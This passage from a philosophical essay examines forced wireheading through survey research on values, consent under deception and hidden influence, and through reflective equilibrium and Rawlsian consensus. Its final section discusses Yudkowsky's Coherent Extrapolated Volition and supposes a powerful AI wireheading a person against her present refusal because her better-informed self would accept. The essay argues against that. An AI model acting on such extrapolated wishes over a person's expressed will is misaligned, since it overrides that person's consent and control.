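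By 2012, Schwartz had findings from 82 countries, and the average ranking of values was still similar in most groups. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. This finding doesn't show which values people rank highest.

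Witte and colleagues (2020) object to averaging individuals' scores at all, because averages lose information about how values conflict within each person. In an extreme case, half a town might rate self-direction 6 and conformity 2, and the other half the reverse. Both values would average 4, though no resident rated either one 4.

The ranking is weaker evidence against forced wireheading than it first appears. Forced wireheading would override self-direction, which ranked second, to supply more pleasure, which ranked seventh. But people were rating the principles that guide their own lives, not what others may do to them, so a dictator who prizes his own independence would score high on self-direction even if he denied it to everyone else. The low rank of pleasure is also hard to interpret. Someone with a comfortable life may not need enjoyment as a guiding principle, and someone in constant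 pain may care far more about relief than about anything they would call pleasure.

Benevolence could support either side. Marta's brother-in-law presumably put the antidepressant in her soup because he cared about her. We could know that most people put kindness to their families first and still know little about whether they think kindness permits secrecy.

People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022, when people had to choose between freedom and security, majorities in most countries chose security. Schwartz's respondents, who didn't have to choose, rated self-direction at least as important as security. So to learn what people think about consent, researchers have to ask them about it directly.

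### What people count as consent

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave participants short stories in which someone agrees to something because of a deliberate lie, and the liar knows the person would have refused if told the truth. Participants rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

| The lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
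|---|---|---|
| A man says he is single to a woman who refuses to sleep with married men | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon says insurance will cover an ankle operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police say they are looking for drugs when they want guns | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller says a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |
| A man conceals that he has HIV and infects his partner | 52 | 49 |

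Participants disapproved of the liars. They rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness but still thought the woman had consented. Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative American sample, and most people again saw consent in all five.

Sommers tested whether participants meant only that the person had said yes by giving 111 people one of two stories. In one, Kevin lies to Ann about being married, and in the other he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him. An earlier group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. Ann says yes in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Many participants explained that Ann could have said no when Kevin lied but had no real choice when he threatened her.

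Another experiment is closer to wireheading because the change is made to an unconscious person. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon offers to correct a bunion during the same operation. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version, he truthfully tells her that it won't, she refuses, and he operates on the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies that it will, and she agrees. Participants gave her an average consent rating of 8 when she had refused and 42 when he had deceived her, and they thought the deceiving surgeon deserved less punishment for operating.

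A rating of 42 is well below the 67 for the ankle operation, though both surgeons tell almost the same lie. When participants imagined themselves as jurors, 60 per cent also said the deceiving surgeon had committed battery. So the claim that ordinary people think consent survives deception is weaker for medicine than the other stories suggest, and the exact ratings seem to depend heavily on the details.

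Sommers thinks the best explanation is that people distinguish lies about what an activity essentially is from lies about something more peripheral. A man who gets into a woman's bed by pretending to be his twin brother lies about something more basic than a man who lies about his marital status. On this account, a patient who swallows a tranquilliser that her doctor calls a vitamin has not consented, because she was wrong about what she was taking. Someone who accepts a brain implant after a salesman lies about its price or side effects might still count as consenting. Philosophers and courts usually take a stricter view, with good reason, since a patient can care most about the side effects.

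Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked whether consent has to come from a well-made decision or only from a person able to make one. In their first experiment, 364 people read about a man who agrees to surgery, sex or a police search. He thinks it over carefully, is able to but doesn't bother, or is incapable of doing so. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings for valid consent were 5.98 for the careful man, 6.38 for the careless one and 4.78 for the incapable one.

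In the second experiment, with 384 people, the careless man agreed to surgery on impulse, under pressure from friends, without learning about it first, or because of a superstition. Participants read that he would have refused if he had thought properly. His average rating was 5.93, not significantly different from the careful man's 6.15. The incapable man's was 5.21.

The third experiment tested whether these judgments affect what people think should happen next. Jessica, a hospital patient, agrees to let Sam sell her precious bracelet, and a stranger buys it. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81 per cent of participants said the bracelet now belonged to the buyer. That fell to 57 per cent when she had been careless, and to 21 per cent when strong medication had left her unable to think. Carelessness also lowered the ratings for valid consent, perhaps because some participants doubted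 that a woman recovering in hospital could think clearly. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers excluded about half of the 303 people they recruited, mostly for failing simple comprehension checks.

Most people seem to think that an adult who is able to decide may decide badly, which agrees with the legal rule that an unwise choice isn't proof of incapacity. But in the first two experiments, even the average rating for the incapable man was above the midpoint of the scale, though no competent surgeon would rely on his answer.

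These judgments would protect people from some kinds of wireheading much better than others. The clerk who lost her need for sleep never agreed to the drug, so her case resembles Sophia's refusal more than any of the successful lies. An accountant who accepted a permanent electrode one afternoon because he was bored would probably count as consenting. So might Colin, since his assistant influenced what he wanted but left his ability to decide intact. A government that treated consent as loosely as the participants did could wirehead many people by giving them a misleading leaflet.

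### Hidden influence and family decisions

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, and Lucia Reisch, a German behavioural economist, have surveyed opinion on "nudges", policies that steer people without removing any options. Sunstein's 2016 survey of 563 Americans found that about 87 per cent approved of requiring chain restaurants to display calories. Only 41 per cent approved of requiring cinemas to discourage smoking and overeating with subliminal advertisements, which flash past too quickly for people to notice.

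Both policies aim to improve people's health, and open campaigns against smoking and obesity are popular, so the method probably explains most of the difference. Reisch and Sunstein surveyed representative samples in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom and found majority support for most nudges, but the subliminal advertisements were again among the least popular. People may have doubted that such advertisements work, or resented paying for a cinema ticket and getting a health campaign. Even so, four in ten Americans were willing to let the government influence them without their noticing, more than one would expect if everybody thought hidden influence was plainly wrong.

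Sunstein, Reisch and Julius Rauber extended the surveys in 2018 to Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. Overwhelming majorities in China and South Korea approved of nearly everything on the list, while support in Japan was much lower. The researchers suggest that trust in government may explain some of this. People in China may also have been less willing to criticise a government policy in front of a researcher. Either way, we can infer little from people's approval of a health policy about whether they would accept an electrode. The surveys do show that not everyone opposes hidden influence.

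People also disagree about who should decide. In 1995 Leslie Blackhall and colleagues reported a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, with 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Sixty-five per cent of European Americans and 60 per cent of African Americans said a patient should make the decisions about life support, compared with 41 per cent of Mexican Americans and 28 per cent of Korean Americans. Only 47 per cent of the Korean Americans thought a doctor should tell a patient that she had cancer that had spread. Many who disagreed wanted the family to deal with such matters.

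The philosopher Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that this is a real difference of principle. On his account, the Western idea of autonomy requires self-determination, while the East Asian idea requires families to decide together and is based on the view that what is good for the patient doesn't depend only on what she wants. If he is right, the rule that only the patient's own consent counts is neither neutral nor universally accepted.

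Much of the practical conflict disappears if doctors ask patients how they want to make decisions, as Blackhall and colleagues recommended. A Korean grandmother may say that her son should hear the diagnosis and choose the treatment. She has then delegated the decision, and a doctor who insisted on giving her the details to respect her autonomy would be overriding her wishes. But a doctor who assumed that every Korean American wanted to delegate would be wrong about more than a quarter of those in Blackhall and colleagues' survey.

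Asking doesn't settle what to do if the grandmother wants to decide for herself and her son objects. On a strongly family-centred view, she might not have the final say. But respondents who preferred the family to decide weren't asked what should happen when a competent patient protests, so their answers don't support letting a son have his mother sedated over her objections.

### From shared values to what is right

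Even if all these surveys had found that everyone in the world puts self-direction first, that finding would only describe people's attitudes. To conclude that forced wireheading is wrong, we need a further premise, such as that we ought to respect what people value. Someone who rejects that premise can accept every figure in the surveys without accepting the conclusion. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining how.

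In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Critics have often replied that "desirable" means worthy of desire, and that people desire plenty of worthless things. This reply isn't decisive, because Mill claimed only to be offering evidence. But his argument creates a problem for any hedonist who wants to impose pleasure, because people also desire self-direction, which makes it desirable by the same test. Mill answered that people who want such things for their own sake want them as parts of their happiness, which makes happiness much broader than anything an electrode supplies.

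The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed when agreement is good evidence. If 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. A large survey can therefore make us very confident in either a true or a mistaken answer, depending on how well people judge the question and whether they judge it independently.

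Schwartz and Bardi suggest that parents, teachers and leaders everywhere encourage values that help groups to survive. Groups need loyal and helpful members, so benevolence comes first. They also need people who work hard and think of new solutions, and they need to let members get something for themselves, because people who get nothing eventually stop contributing. If this explanation is right, values might be similar across the world because societies face similar problems, whether or not those values are correct. That wouldn't discredit the values, since helping people to live together may be a large part of what morality is for. But it would make agreement across 63 countries weaker evidence that the values are correct than if each country had reached them independently.

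Large majorities have also been badly wrong about what may be done to people without their consent. In 1937 *Fortune* magazine found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured compulsory sterilisation of people then called mental defectives. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. Approval had risen to 94 per cent by 2021.

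It is more plausible that the majority who supported sterilisation in 1937 were mistaken than that sterilisation was right then and became wrong later. The second view follows if morality is simply what the majority believes. Supporters relied on false beliefs about heredity and gave little weight to the people who would be sterilised, so we can call them mistaken without just preferring our own opinions. We can ask of any majority whether its beliefs are true and whether it gives enough weight to the people affected. People who oppose wireheading may know little about it, and many of Weijers's participants misunderstood or rejected parts of the experience machine story.

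Values that are right for the majority may also be wrong for somebody else. Suppose a town of 1,000 people divides over the wire as Weijers's students did over Nozick's machine, with 840 against and 160 in favour. The majority's opposition is no reason to deny the wire to the 160, and if fashion changed and the numbers reversed, that would be no reason to force it on those who still objected. Asking each person suits both groups better than a single decision for everyone. The town could still have reasons to restrict the wire, for example if parents who used it stopped looking after their children.

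Surveys are least useful when the proposed act would change the answers. If governments wireheaded everyone and then repeated Schwartz's questionnaire, pleasure might well come first in every country. But a rule that earlier values always prevail would have kept American opinion on marriage as it was in 1958. Americans changed their minds after decades of argument, protest and personal contact, and anyone could object during that time. Whether new values should count depends on how people came to hold them, which rankings from before and after can't show.

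### Adjusting principles and judgments

Philosophers have proposed several ways to use people's moral judgments without treating them as infallible. The best known is reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with our most confident judgments about particular cases and look for a principle that would explain them. Where the principle and a judgment conflict, we think about both and revise whichever then seems less secure, continuing until they fit. Most philosophers now also include scientific findings and wider theories.

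Four earlier cases show how this works for forced wireheading.

| Case | "Make people as happy as possible" | "Never change a mind without consent" | "Ask people who can decide, and act for the good of those who can't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ambulance crew sedates an unconscious cyclist who needs surgery | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| A nurse relieves Edith's constant terror with a safe drug | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
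| A doctor secretly ends the clerk's need for sleep | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Officials treat Ruth after she refuses | Allows it if force costs little | Forbids it | Forbids it |

Most people would accept the first two acts and reject the others, so the last principle fits best. But it would also forbid medicating a dangerous prisoner who understands the drug and refuses it. If we think such treatment is sometimes justified, we have to add an exception for protecting other people. Crutchfield would then argue that it covers his secret moral enhancement, and we would have to decide whether to tighten the exception, perhaps by requiring evidence of a specific danger and a procedure that the person can challenge.

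Surveys can show which of our judgments other people share. A philosopher who finds that most people think deceived patients consent should at least ask whether she has missed something. Philosophers' examples can also correct popular views. Sommers quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of someone who sprinkles arsenic on scrambled eggs, thinking it is salt. Hardly anyone would say that he agreed to be poisoned. People who think that false beliefs never matter to consent would have to give up that view or explain why arsenic is different, for example by distinguishing essential lies from peripheral ones.

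Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium gives too much authority to our starting judgments, which may be left over from religion, prejudice or our evolutionary past. A total hedonist could follow the method carefully and still support treating Ruth by force. He would dismiss our reaction to the clerk as a fear of secret injections and keep the principle of making people as happy as possible, and his views would be consistent. If people remain convinced that the doctor wronged the clerk, the method gives them a good reason to oppose forced wireheading, but it doesn't require the hedonist to agree.

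### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls later stopped expecting everyone to reach the same moral theory. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

People with different values could support a ban on the state wireheading people, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may oppose such wireheading because she thinks God gave people reason and free will to use. A follower of Kant may say that it treats people as things to be adjusted. Mill would expect officials to be bad judges of other people's happiness. A Korean son who believes that families should make medical decisions has no reason to want a ministry to make them. They don't have to agree on what makes life go well, or even on whether permanent bliss would be good.

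International law already contains some agreement of this sort. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which more than 170 states have joined, forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent. States with very different official philosophies agreed to this, although governments sometimes sign treaties they don't intend to follow, and the clause covers experiments, not established treatments.

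The agreement weakens as the cases become more specific. The Korean son might oppose the ministry and still think he and his sisters could decide for their mother. The total hedonist supports the ban only while it produces the most pleasure. Rawls would have called that support a truce rather than a consensus, because it depends on circumstances and not on commitment to the principle.

Rawls also counted only the views of people he called reasonable, meaning roughly those who are willing to live with others on fair terms despite deep disagreement. Someone who wants to rewire everyone who disagrees with him isn't reasonable in this sense. Excluding him makes the consensus easier to reach, but the argument then gives him no reason to care about fair terms. The rest of us can still use it to work out what law we could all live under, which may be more useful than convincing him.

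### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious use of human values in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He thought a very powerful artificial intelligence should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on that rather than on people's present wishes or its programmers' favourite theory. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred should give him box B.

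Yudkowsky wanted the machine to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This avoids several of the problems with surveys. The Americans who supported sterilisation because of false beliefs about heredity would not count as supporters once the machine had corrected those beliefs. If, on reflection, a sixth of humanity would want the wire and the rest would not, people's wishes would conflict over wiring everybody but might well agree on letting each person choose.

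The result is less comforting if almost everyone would want permanent bliss after learning enough about it. Ruth might refuse today even though her better-informed self would accept. A machine that followed her extrapolated wishes could then wirehead her against her will. Her extrapolated self might also object to force, in which case the machine should leave her alone. Nobody can know whether she would object without carrying out the extrapolation.

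The answer also depends on what counts as knowing more. Ruth can learn the medical risks and read what other users say, but she may not fully know what the wire is like until she has tried it. If the machine models a Ruth who has spent a month on the wire, it will repeat the mistake of asking people after the change. If it leaves the experience out, her better-informed self will lack the most important fact. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single person could take in every life open to her and compare them fairly, because living some of those lives would change how she judged the others. The wire is an extreme example because changing Ruth's judgment is part of what it does.

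Even an accurate extrapolation wouldn't amount to consent. In a 1973 article on Rawls, Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, a buyer can't take it on Tuesday and leave the money. What Ruth would want if she knew more can be a reason to give her the information and ask her again. Fred can look inside the boxes, and if he still wants box A after seeing the diamond in box B, he should have it.
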